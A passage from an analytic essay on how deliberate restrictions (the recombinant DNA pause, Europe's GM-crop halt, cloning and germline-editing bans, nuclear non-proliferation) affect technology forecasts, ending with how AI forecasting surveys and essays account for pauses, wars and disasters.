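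Even so, the restrictions outlasted the reasons for them. The 1976 guidelines allowed amendments, but Walters thought their main fault was the lack of a clear process for timely revision. Fredrickson wrote that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because they restricted the experiments that could have shown whether the rules were needed. When a moratorium can end only on evidence of safety, a forecaster should check whether anyone is allowed to collect that evidence.

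### Europe's halt to genetically modified crops

The European Union's halt on approving new genetically modified (GM) crops also had a stated condition for ending. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU had not approved a new GM crop since October 1998. It passed the rules in 2003, and in May 2004 it approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for import.

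The formal halt lasted about five and a half years and ended after governments met the condition. But European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, a maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt. Regulators approved a GM potato for industrial starch in 2010, but it sold poorly and a court annulled the approval in 2013. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to opt out of growing GM crops, and 17 of the 28 did so for their whole territory.

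Farmers elsewhere adopted the crops quickly. An industry-backed organisation counted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops worldwide in 1996, 40 million in 1999, 81 million in 2004 and 190 million in 2019. The EU had about 0.11 million hectares in 2019, less than a thousandth of the total, and nearly all of it was in Spain.

It is hard to say how much Europe would have planted otherwise. Its share would probably have been modest anyway, because much of the world's GM area is soya and cotton, and Europeans grow relatively little of either. There was some European demand, since Spanish farmers have at times used the GM variety for about a third of their maize, mainly in regions where a stem-boring caterpillar damages the crop.

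The halt had lasting effects because companies and voters adjusted to it. The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012 and stopped developing GM crops for the European market. Once companies leave, fewer people lobby for approvals and farmers have fewer products to ask for. The ministers who decided whether to resume also had less reason to do so than the scientists at Asilomar. Those in countries with hostile voters gained little from an approval, and Europeans already had plenty of food. The formula for a temporary pause in the section on competing risks assumes that work resumes at its old pace, which did not happen here after the legal halt ended.

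Whether an unconditional forecast about GM crops would have been right depends on the region and on what counts as use. By 2010, farmers were planting GM crops on a large scale in some parts of the world, but not in Europe. Europe does import large amounts of GM soya to feed its animals, so a forecast that Europeans would use GM crops would have been right in that sense.

If governments decide independently, a global ban is much less likely than a ban in one place. If five regions each have a 40% chance of banning a technology, the chance that all five ban it is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. But governments copy one another, and exporters follow the rules of their largest customers. If there is a 10% chance of a food scare that would make every region ban genetically engineered crops, the chance of a worldwide ban is at least 10%, even if the regions otherwise decide independently.

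Forecasts of crops are less helpful than forecasts of reactors. In a foreword on farming in the 1990s, the Office of Technology Assessment expected many new technologies, including those from biotechnology, to become available that decade. It added that they would arrive in circumstances "unlike any met by past technologies" and raised questions about food safety and social costs. American farmers were planting GM soya and maize by 1996. But availability doesn't determine how many hectares farmers will plant, and the foreword gave no probability that the public would object, so it offers no way to score a forecast of Europe's halt.

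The EU may be loosening its rules. In December 2025, negotiators for its governments and parliament provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the GM requirements. The agreement covers plants with changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding, so the restrictions on older kinds of GM crops would remain.

### The human clones that never came

A clone is a genetic copy of another organism. To clone an adult animal, scientists put the nucleus of one of its cells into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed, then place the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. Around 1970 several eminent biologists predicted that someone would soon clone a human. Reason's *The New Biology* (1972) collected three of these forecasts. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, made a fourth in *Moving Toward the Clonal Man* (1971), predicting that a human clone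 would most likely be born within 20 to 50 years (quoted in India Environment Portal's *Humans may follow*, 1999).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Lederberg | Human clones only a few years away | Mid-1970s | No confirmed human clone |
| Robert Sinsheimer | Cloned mammals, including humans, in as little as a decade | 1982 at the earliest | First clone of an adult mammal born in 1996 |
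| James Bonner | "Carbon copies of people" within 15 years | 1987 | No confirmed human clone |
| James Watson | First human clone within 20 to 50 years | 1991–2021 | No confirmed human clone |

The shorter forecasts, Lederberg's and Bonner's, failed because they were wrong about the technology, not because of bans. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, nine years after Bonner's deadline. Most laws against human cloning came after scientists announced her birth in 1997.

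Watson's forecast is a better test of prevention, because its last 24 years came after that announcement. He also said that cloning would come sooner if some nation actively promoted it, and no nation did. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001 and many other countries have done the same, although the United States has no federal ban. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration that called on its members to prohibit human cloning.

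After Dolly, journalists were as confident as the biologists had been, but more cautious about giving dates. Discover's *A Clone of One's Own* called the first human clone "only a matter of time", a forecast that can't be scored because it has no date.

### Edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. It became a practical possibility after 2012, when researchers showed that CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, could cut DNA at a chosen place. In 2015 a group of scientists and lawyers, including Berg and Baltimore, publicly discouraged anyone from using it to make babies. *Trust in Science* points out that events closely followed those of the 1970s, moving from informal discussions to a published letter and then a large conference.

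An international summit in December 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed with clinical use of human germline editing until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Laboratory tests can in principle settle the first condition. But nobody has said how to measure agreement in society or who would announce it, so the second condition could keep the restraint in place indefinitely.

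In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. By then a third edited child had been born.

In March 2019, a group that again included Berg responded by calling for a worldwide moratorium, perhaps for five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never formally adopted it, but most already had prohibitions, which were not temporary. A review in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has prevented the drug regulator from considering any application to try it. This ban is a clause in an annual spending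 law, so it lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

Commercial interest has revived. In 2025 several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to study embryo editing as a way to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would not start a pregnancy unless research showed the method was safe. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium.

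The 2015 statements gave no date for the first birth of a gene-edited baby, so they cannot be scored as forecasts. A forecaster would also have needed to specify whether the forecast was for the first birth or for routine use. The prohibitions did not prevent the first births, which took one determined researcher and a small team. But they have so far kept such births from becoming common, which would take clinics, paying customers and regulators. A risk of prohibition should therefore lower a forecast of routine use much more than a forecast of the first case.

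### Norms, weak demand or unsafe methods

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in July 2026 that moral norms explain why people do not clone humans or engineer genetically superior children. He was discussing whether similar norms could restrain AI research. He says that intellectuals of every kind discussed eugenics between about 1880 and 1920, and generally assumed that people would practise it once they knew how. They would be bewildered, he says, to learn that their descendants acquired the ability and hardly used it. In his view, most researchers do not want to do such work because they came to think it was wrong, so they refrain even without inspectors watching every laboratory.

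If Ord is right, forecasters who consider only incentives and enforcement will underestimate deliberate prevention. The recombinant DNA pause partly supports him, since scientists obeyed it without any law. He Jiankui's case is weaker support, because neither norms nor surveillance stopped him in time. But hardly anyone has openly followed his example, and the condemnation he received is a plausible reason.

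Scientists who broke these norms could also be penalised. He Jiankui went to prison. Earlier, in 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. Walters recounts that the NIH investigated him and restricted his research funding. Scientists who depend on grants therefore have a reason to respect a norm even if they don't share it.

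Another explanation is that cloning methods were not good enough. The Center for Genetics and Society's *First monkeys and then us* says that the cloning controversy of the early 2000s faded partly because scientists could not clone monkeys. The centre opposes human cloning, so it had reason to credit moral argument instead. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same technique. They had needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to produce two healthy animals, and had used cells from a fetus, not an adult. Few parents or doctors would accept such odds for a child, whatever they thought of cloning in principle.

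Demand was also weak. Couples who risk passing on a serious disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so very few need editing. Cloning offers even less to most people who want children. Still, Richard Seed, an American physicist, announced plans for a commercial cloning clinic in Chicago, and a company linked to the Raelian religious movement claimed a cloned baby in 2002 but never proved it. They were willing to break the norm but showed no sign of having the necessary skill. Perhaps only the few hundred people who could do the work need to accept a norm for it to hold.

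The history of fertility treatment suggests that norms give way when demand is strong and the method works. Many people condemned in vitro fertilisation before the first birth in 1978, and it is now routine. In 2015 Britain legalised mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small part of an embryo's DNA, a change that daughters can pass on to their children. Doctors reported the first eight British births from the treatment in 2025. American companies also sell tests that rank embryos by their predicted risk of disease, and in some cases by predicted intelligence, so the early eugenicists might find current practice less bewildering than Ord supposes.

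As with reactors and supersonic aircraft, the explanations are hard to separate. Moral disapproval keeps money and talented scientists away from human cloning, which keeps the method unsafe, and that danger is one of the main reasons people give for disapproving. A forecaster may expect today's restraint to survive a technical breakthrough if they treat it as purely moral, or to collapse at once if they treat it as purely technical. The start-ups of 2025 could help settle this. If they make embryo editing safe in animals and governments still refuse to allow it in humans, that would be much better evidence for Ord's view than the restraint so far.

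## How often technologies are stopped, and what that does to forecasts

Nuclear power, supersonic airliners and genetic engineering show how an interruption can spoil a forecast. These examples are famous because something interrupted them, so forecasters can't use them alone to estimate how often interruptions happen. That estimate needs a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases, so forecasters also have to count the technologies that nobody stopped.

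Suppose people forecast 1,000 technologies, and opponents try to stop 50 of them and succeed with 10. Opponents have then stopped 1% of all the technologies and 20% of those they tried to stop. The 20% is the better starting point for forecasting a technology that already has organised opponents. A historian who collects only the 10 successful attempts will find that prevention worked every time.

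A fair sample would consist of forecasts collected before the outcomes were known, because people who look back tend to remember dramatic cases. Each forecaster would also have to state whether they assumed development would continue uninterrupted, and researchers would have to find the cause of each miss to distinguish bans from engineering failures.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener added to their "surprise-free" projections a list of 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. They wrote that responsible opinion could be found to argue that each one was highly likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. They attached no condition to that statement, so it is unclear whether the list also assumed a future without surprises.

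In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate the list on a five-point scale. It ran from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "Not Yet" to "What?", for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the innovations counted as accurate based on their average rating. The figure was about 80% in computers and communications and below 50% in every other field. Albright advised forecasters to look for sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost.

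The experts did not record why a prediction had failed, so a researcher could reasonably blame deliberate prevention for two of the four worst-rated misses or for none. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, those four were human hibernation for short periods, human hibernation for long periods, nuclear explosives for mining and other civilian uses, and cheap missile defence. Nobody banned hibernation. Soviet engineers did set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, but cost and fear of fallout counted against the idea elsewhere. A 1972 treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences for thirty years, though cheap and effective ones would have been very hard to build anyway.

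Muehlhauser concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been hugely overconfident. He considered whether they had meant a success rate lower than 90–95%, but they also separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds from one-to-five to five-to-one. Five-to-one odds imply a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred were more likely than that.

More than half of the innovations failed to appear on time. If the forecasters' figure of 90–95% assumed no interruptions, they were well calibrated only if interruptions caused between 82% and 91% of the misses. That is hard to believe, because the period from 1967 to 2000 was fairly free of the largest surprises, with no world war or nuclear war.

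### Larger studies of old forecasts

Open Philanthropy, the funder Muehlhauser worked for, commissioned a much larger study. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's book and the 1964 Delphi study by Gordon and Helmer. The forecasts covered economics, population and natural resources as well as technology, and all looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team could establish the outcome for 435 of them. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late and still count.

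Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) had found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Some groups of forecasts have been much more accurate than Kahn and Wiener's. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that experts rated the average accuracy of forecasts from the 1990s at 0.76.

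Mullins classified each forecast by its method, time frame, subject, publication type, place of origin and the region it covered, but not by the reason it failed. Long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This is limited evidence that interruptions seldom delay technologies, because Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that eventually happened. A technology that governments had banned for good would have no arrival date, so the comparison would exclude it.

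### Japan's list of reasons

The Japanese government's technology surveys come closest to a fair sample. About every five years since 1971, the government has asked large panels of specialists when they expect hundreds of specific advances. Around 2009, expert groups judged whether each of the 4,320 advances in the first five surveys had been achieved fully, partly or not at all. Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that about 70% had been achieved at least partly.

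That figure depends heavily on whether partial successes count. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, assesses each survey about 20 years later. For the fifth survey, from 1992, experts judged 10% of topics fully realised and another 58% partly realised, so the success rate is 10% without the partial successes and 68% with them. The assessors also did not compare actual dates with predicted ones, so a topic that came true ten years late still counted as a success.

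An earlier assessment overstated the first survey's accuracy. NISTEP, the national institute that now runs the surveys, reported in *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* that 64% of the 530 topics it checked had come true at least partly. But the sample included every topic due before 1991 and only those later topics that had already come true.

To explain each missed forecast, the 2009 assessors chose among technical problems, social problems, cost, a rival technology and low need. Technical problems were the most common reason overall. In the fourth and fifth surveys, a rival technology was the reason for about 30% of the misses in communications, according to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article (2010).

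The list of reasons had no category for a ban or a disaster. The nearest, "social problem", was very broad. Yokoo's examples include a regulatory standard for releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment and a plan to spend 1% of the cost of public buildings on their appearance, which is not a regulatory matter. Another is performing organ transplants as often as Europe and the United States then did. Surgeons already knew how to do them, so the obstacle was specific to Japan.

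NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) reports that many of the energy topics from the 1977 survey that failed for social reasons involved nuclear power. Many alternative fuels in the 1977 survey, which followed the oil crisis, failed because of cost after oil prices settled down. But a failure attributed to cost can also result from prevention, as may have happened with American reactors.

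Yokoo lists 13 developments from the fifth survey that experts had ranked among the most important and expected by 2009, but that had not happened. Assessors blamed social problems, alone or with other causes, for three of them: the disposal of high-level nuclear waste, a new educational organisation for earth scientists, and a higher cancer survival rate. Only nuclear waste looks like a case of deliberate prevention. Prevention therefore accounts for 8% of these misses, or 23% if all three cases are counted.

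The surveys also predicted some developments much too late. In 1992, specialists expected 46 life science developments to happen after 2010, but 29 had happened at least partly by the end of 2009. Shortly before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, specialists in the sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned in 2015. Lowering every estimate to allow for bans may correct some forecasts but worsen those that were already too pessimistic.

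These surveys could support a better test, because specialists also said in advance what might hold each topic back. In 1992 they most often cited technical constraints (for 83% of topics), cost (32%) and research funding (16%). A researcher could check whether topics expected to face social or legal obstacles failed more often than the rest. The Institute for Future Engineering has since reassessed the surveys of the 1990s, and its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) says such reassessments can help explain why topics failed.

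### Collections of restrained technologies

The research group AI Impacts has looked directly for what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading.

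AI Impacts investigated three cases on its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Another 11 are plausible but uninvestigated, including nanotechnology, airships and fracking. Three other entries, such as the periods when AI research slowed, fall outside the definition. AI Impacts accepted all three cases it investigated and does not say how many candidates it rejected, so we can't tell from the list how many of the other 11 would be accepted after investigation.

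Even the three accepted cases are open to doubt. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts reviewed them in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* and thought their main weakness was the difficulty of telling who actually had an incentive to pursue the technology. Deliberately infecting volunteers in vaccine trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more by finishing sooner. Researchers also ran at least 60 deliberate-infection trials for various diseases between 1970 and 2018, so ethics boards had restricted the method without stopping it.

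Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Korzekwa's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and could bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Korzekwa was not surprised that no country had tried it, because warming is not yet very costly. He found the lack of research harder to explain unless people were deliberately holding back. Most climate scientists oppose the research, and environmental groups have campaigned against specific experiments.

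Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, counted about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and said that many needed much more investigation. The examples in his essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) have very different causes. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft because of risk and cost. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. The last example is not prevention, so the 160 cases cannot be used as a count of prevented technologies.

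Maas thinks such lists understate restraint, because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces and historians may assume it would never have worked. He is probably right about history as a whole. But the undercount matters less for correcting published forecasts, because a project that a government dropped in secret before anyone forecast it cannot make a forecast wrong.

### Restraint or lack of interest

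In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace points out that most possible machines are never built because they are worthless. One of her examples is a machine for spreading caviar on roads. She contrasts these with technologies that seem valuable but that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, including nuclear energy, human cloning and some medical research.

Neglect can also delay valuable technologies. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Nobody had banned penicillin, but if the cause had been less well documented, a historian might have mistaken the 11-year delay for deliberate restraint.

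The best evidence of restraint is that someone with the money and skill to develop a technology wanted to go ahead and an objection stopped them. The evidence is stronger if people used the technology where the rules allowed it, as farmers did with genetically modified crops. Maas suggests that electric cars lost their early share of the American market partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. But batteries were also poor, and electric cars didn't stay dominant in any country, so a cultural explanation needs more evidence than the sales figures.

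### When prevention fails

A list of restrained technologies leaves out those that people tried to stop and couldn't. Nuclear weapons are a useful case because people made forecasts about them, and some attempts to prevent them failed while others succeeded. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the plan was never adopted. In 1949 American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb in mid-1953, or in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one within months, as Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

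Later forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defence secretary had told him that eight more states might have them by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. China and Israel did, India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six weapons and dismantled them. The other four have never had their own. Robichaud says forecasters had assumed the obstacles were technical rather than political. In effect, their forecasts depended on an unstated condition that nothing would interrupt development.

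Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Robichaud credits treaties, export controls, alliances, threats and a growing norm against the bomb with keeping the number that low, but he says most governments also weighed the costs and benefits and decided they didn't want one. Researchers can therefore code a country without nuclear weapons as a case of either successful prevention or lack of demand. The same measures did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building the bomb, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite a treaty against them.

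### One country or the whole world

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments have undertaken or considered. Ten countries, including South Africa, have built their own weapons, so between 68% and 74% of the programmes ended without a bomb. A forecaster could start from that rate to estimate whether a particular government would succeed, but not whether nuclear weapons would exist at all, because that required only one success, which came in 1945.

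Most of the restraint in these collections is local. AI Impacts limits its nuclear power case to "some countries" and qualifies its entries on fracking and genetically modified crops in a similar way. Korzekwa argues that social norms usually don't spread between countries, but that scientists can spread them more widely because they belong to international communities. He gives geoengineering as his example.

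Local restrictions can still slow a technology everywhere. Korzekwa notes that the cost of making something tends to fall by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. Suppose that fraction is 20% and half of the world's customers live in countries that ban the product. Manufacturers will have made half as many units, so they are one doubling behind and their costs are 25% higher than they would have been without the bans. A forecast that ignored the bans would be too high even for sales in the other countries.

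### How long restrictions last

Some of the best-documented restrictions lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Restriction | Length |
|---|---|
| Scientists' pause on recombinant DNA experiments | 7 months |
| EU halt on approving genetically modified crops | about 5½ years |
| US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines | about 30 years |
| Swedish ban on new reactor projects | 30 years |
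| Taboo on geoengineering research | 32 years |
| US ban on civil supersonic flight over land | over 50 years, not yet lifted |

The vaccine figure comes from Grace, and AI Impacts dates the geoengineering taboo from 1974 to 2006. The median length is about 30 years, but no restriction in the table lasted between 6 and 30 years, so the median is a poor guide to any new one. Short pauses are easy to forget, which probably makes the typical length look longer than it is. Restrictions still in force make it look shorter, because we can count only the years they have lasted so far.

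The delay a restriction causes can be shorter than the restriction itself, as it probably was for supersonic aircraft, or longer, as it was for European crops.

### A rough correction

The share of forecast misses that prevention explains depends on how strictly a researcher defines prevention. For the cancelled American reactors, the strict figure below counts only cases where a state refused certification, while the loose figure counts every mention of regulation.

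| Misses | Due to prevention, strict coding | Due to prevention, loose coding |
|---|---|---|
| 13 important topics from Japan's fifth survey | 8% | 23% |
| 100 cancelled American reactors | 6% | 38% |
| Kahn and Wiener's four worst-rated innovations | 0% | 50% |

The Japanese topics are the most useful of these because they come from a broad survey, though there are only 13 of them and they were not randomly selected. If they are typical, prevention explains 8% to 23% of failures. Since 30% of all topics failed, that is 2% to 7% of all topics. Without prevention, the success rate would have been at most 72% to 77% instead of 70%, because some of the prevented topics might have failed anyway.

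On those figures, a forecaster should lower a 50% forecast that assumes no prevention to between 46% and 48%. Using the loose figure for reactors (38%) would lower it to 43%. A correction this small suits a technology that nobody objects to, but prevention is not spread evenly. If only one topic in ten was controversial and all the prevention fell on those topics, it would have stopped between 23% and 69% of them.

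We can learn even less about catastrophe from these studies. Japan's 4,320 topics all shared the same four decades of history, in which no disaster halted research worldwide, so for estimating the risk of a world war they amount to one observation of about 40 years. Even if such a disaster had a 5% chance of occurring each year, there would be about a 13% chance of going 40 years without one.

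## How AI forecasts treat pauses, wars and disasters

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should advance. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 675 of them said what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the one at the time, and 38% chose a faster one. Because opinion is so divided, readers of AI forecasts need to know whether each forecast already allows for a pause or a ban, as well as for wars and disasters. Forecasters have handled these risks very differently, and some of them did not realise that their own colleagues were making the opposite assumption about whether to allow for them.

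### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Each time it asked nearly the same question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question was about feasibility and included the clause "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

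Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. The third also gave a 10% chance by 2027. These results are now mostly of historical interest because the last respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT launched. Three forecasters whose 2026 views appear below put roughly comparable milestones at 2030, 2034 and 2038.

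The no-interruption clause is older than these surveys. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked conference attendees to give their dates assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Vincent Müller and Bostrom switched to the wording about scientific activity in their 2012–13 survey, and AI Impacts kept that wording.

Neither wording clearly excludes deliberate prevention. A worldwide ban on training large AI models would not stop research in physics, medicine or most of computer science, so human scientific activity would continue. Respondents who took the instruction literally should therefore have allowed for such a ban, but others may have left it out. AI Impacts also did not ask how likely a disruption was, so the survey provides only one of the figures needed for an unconditional forecast.

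The survey contains an accidental test of the clause about disruption. Some respondents, chosen at random, answered a question without the clause. It asked about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later than for the question about tasks, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues mention the missing clause as one possible reason for the gap.

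The risk of interruption probably explains little of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. If arrival and permanent interruption both have constant hazard rates, and the chance of arrival would reach 50% after 24 years without interruption but takes 93 years with it, the interruption hazard must be almost 3% a year, about the same as the arrival hazard. AI researchers would have to believe that the world is about as likely to stop AI for good as to build it. The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Respondents in the second group first dated the automation of four particular jobs and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to go, which probably made them think of the hardest cases.

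Other details of wording also changed forecasts more than a plausible allowance for interruptions would. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it twice as far away. By comparison, adding a 1% yearly chance of permanent interruption to a forecast with a median of 24 years moves the median to only 29 years.

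### Curves that always reach 100%

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaged the resulting cumulative curves. Every such curve approaches 100% over time, so the average does too. The method therefore builds in the assumption that the machines will arrive eventually, whatever the respondents believe.

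A survey respondent might hold the beliefs in the running example from the section on competing risks, with a 10% arrival hazard and a 3% hazard of permanent interruption. If asked for the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 50 years, she would answer 56%, 71% and 77%, and she would not go above 77% for any later date. But the gamma curve that best fits her answers passes 90% within two centuries and keeps rising. If asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90%, she could not truthfully name one.

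The distortion is small near the middle of the forecast, because the curve has to pass close to the answers there, so it probably changed the 2047 date very little. But it means nobody can use the far end of the curve to estimate the chance that such machines never arrive. This simplification is tolerable for the question with the no-interruption clause, since the main remaining reason for "never" would be that the technology is impossible. Grace and colleagues used the same kind of curve for the full automation of labour, though, where respondents were free to consider a permanent ban.

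### Multiplying in the chance of derailment

Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, did the opposite in 2023 and included each interruption separately in their calculation. In their contest essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they estimated the probability that AI would do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They listed ten conditions that all had to be met and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met. Each of the last five conditions was that a particular kind of interruption be avoided.

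| Interruption | Chance of avoiding it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | Governments would react to threatened jobs and national security |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | An early, expensive AGI might itself advise people to slow down |
| War | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan would stop most AI chip production |
| Pandemic | 90% | Engineered diseases would become a greater risk |
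| Depression | 95% | One every 200 years, with a 50% chance of delaying AGI past 2043 |

Multiplying these gives a 38% chance of avoiding all five interruptions. The other five factors were algorithms (60%), a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), low running costs (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and a huge expansion of chip and power production (46%). Their product is 1.06%, which falls to 0.4% when multiplied by the 38%. Without the interruptions, the estimate would be slightly above the 1% limit in the essay's title.

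The five interruptions reduce the probability by almost two-thirds, but only from about 1%, so the reduction is two-thirds of a percentage point. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer disagree with other forecasters mainly about technology and cost. Someone who accepted all their figures for interruptions but gave the technical steps a combined chance of 60% would arrive at a forecast of 23%, and the chance of interruption would be the most important part of that forecast.

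### Dependence and double counting

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer admitted that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defended theirs by saying that each probability already took the earlier steps into account. For example, they assumed that a world close to cheap AGI would face more regulation and a greater risk of war than today's world.

A critic who discussed the essay with the essayists online thought they had not taken this far enough. The critic argued that if chip production had grown as much as the essay requires, much less of it would depend on Taiwan, and a war there would do less harm. Heavy regulation would also have slowed progress on algorithms and hardware, so a world that had completed those steps by 2043 would probably have little regulation. The essayists called the point about Taiwan a great criticism and accepted that they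 may have relied too much on where factories are today.

The same critic questioned the 62% chance of derailment, which would be much too high if interruptions could come only after the technical steps were complete. On the essay's figures, those steps have only about a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, so if they are complete, the last one probably came just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or a ban. The essayists answered that a derailment could come before the steps were complete. They meant the five figures as the chances of escaping interruption in a world that was otherwise on course.

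That is the right quantity to multiply by, but some of the essay's reasons don't fit it well, because they describe governments reacting to an AGI that already exists. The essayists replied that they expected AGI to exist for quite some time before it became cheap enough to meet their definition. This makes the reasoning consistent if that period is long enough for governments to act.

Another reader suspected double counting, because the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War seem to belong to one chain of events. The essayists thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent. They also said they had tried to estimate each risk assuming the others did not occur. Multiplying the figures is correct even when the risks are linked, if each is estimated on the assumption that the interruptions above it in the list have not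 happened.

Even if the figures do not meet this standard, correcting for double counting could not raise the forecast above 1%. If the five risks overlapped as much as possible, the chance of avoiding all of them would equal the lowest of the five individual chances, 70%, and the forecast would be 0.74%. If no two of them could happen together, the chance would be 15% and the forecast 0.16%.

A more serious problem is that the essay omits events that could speed AI up. The first critic proposed three: an international race, an early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of putting an otherwise late technology back on schedule, the forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%. The essayists agreed that they had given such events no explicit probability and that it would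 be very reasonable to do so.

The 5% figures are probably too high if the rest of the essay is right. As the critic acknowledged, these numbers imply that most scenarios that miss the deadline miss it by decades, and only an extraordinary boom could make up for that. But in any forecast of this kind, someone who lists only the events that could delay a technology will tend to overcorrect, and the same event can either delay a technology or speed it up. The essay put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the reader who suspected double counting wondered whether such a war would intensify the race instead of stopping it.

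The critic who raised the objection about Taiwan did not necessarily disagree with the 70% for regulation. But he said he would usually leave regulation out of a forecast, because he wanted to tell people what would happen if nobody acted.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its condition

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario AI 2027, later adopted much the same policy after finding that its members had been making different assumptions. In that scenario, published in April 2025, AI companies automate their own research. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a mathematical model of how soon AI will take over the work of improving AI. Alongside the model's results, members publish all-things-considered forecasts, which adjust for what the model leaves out.

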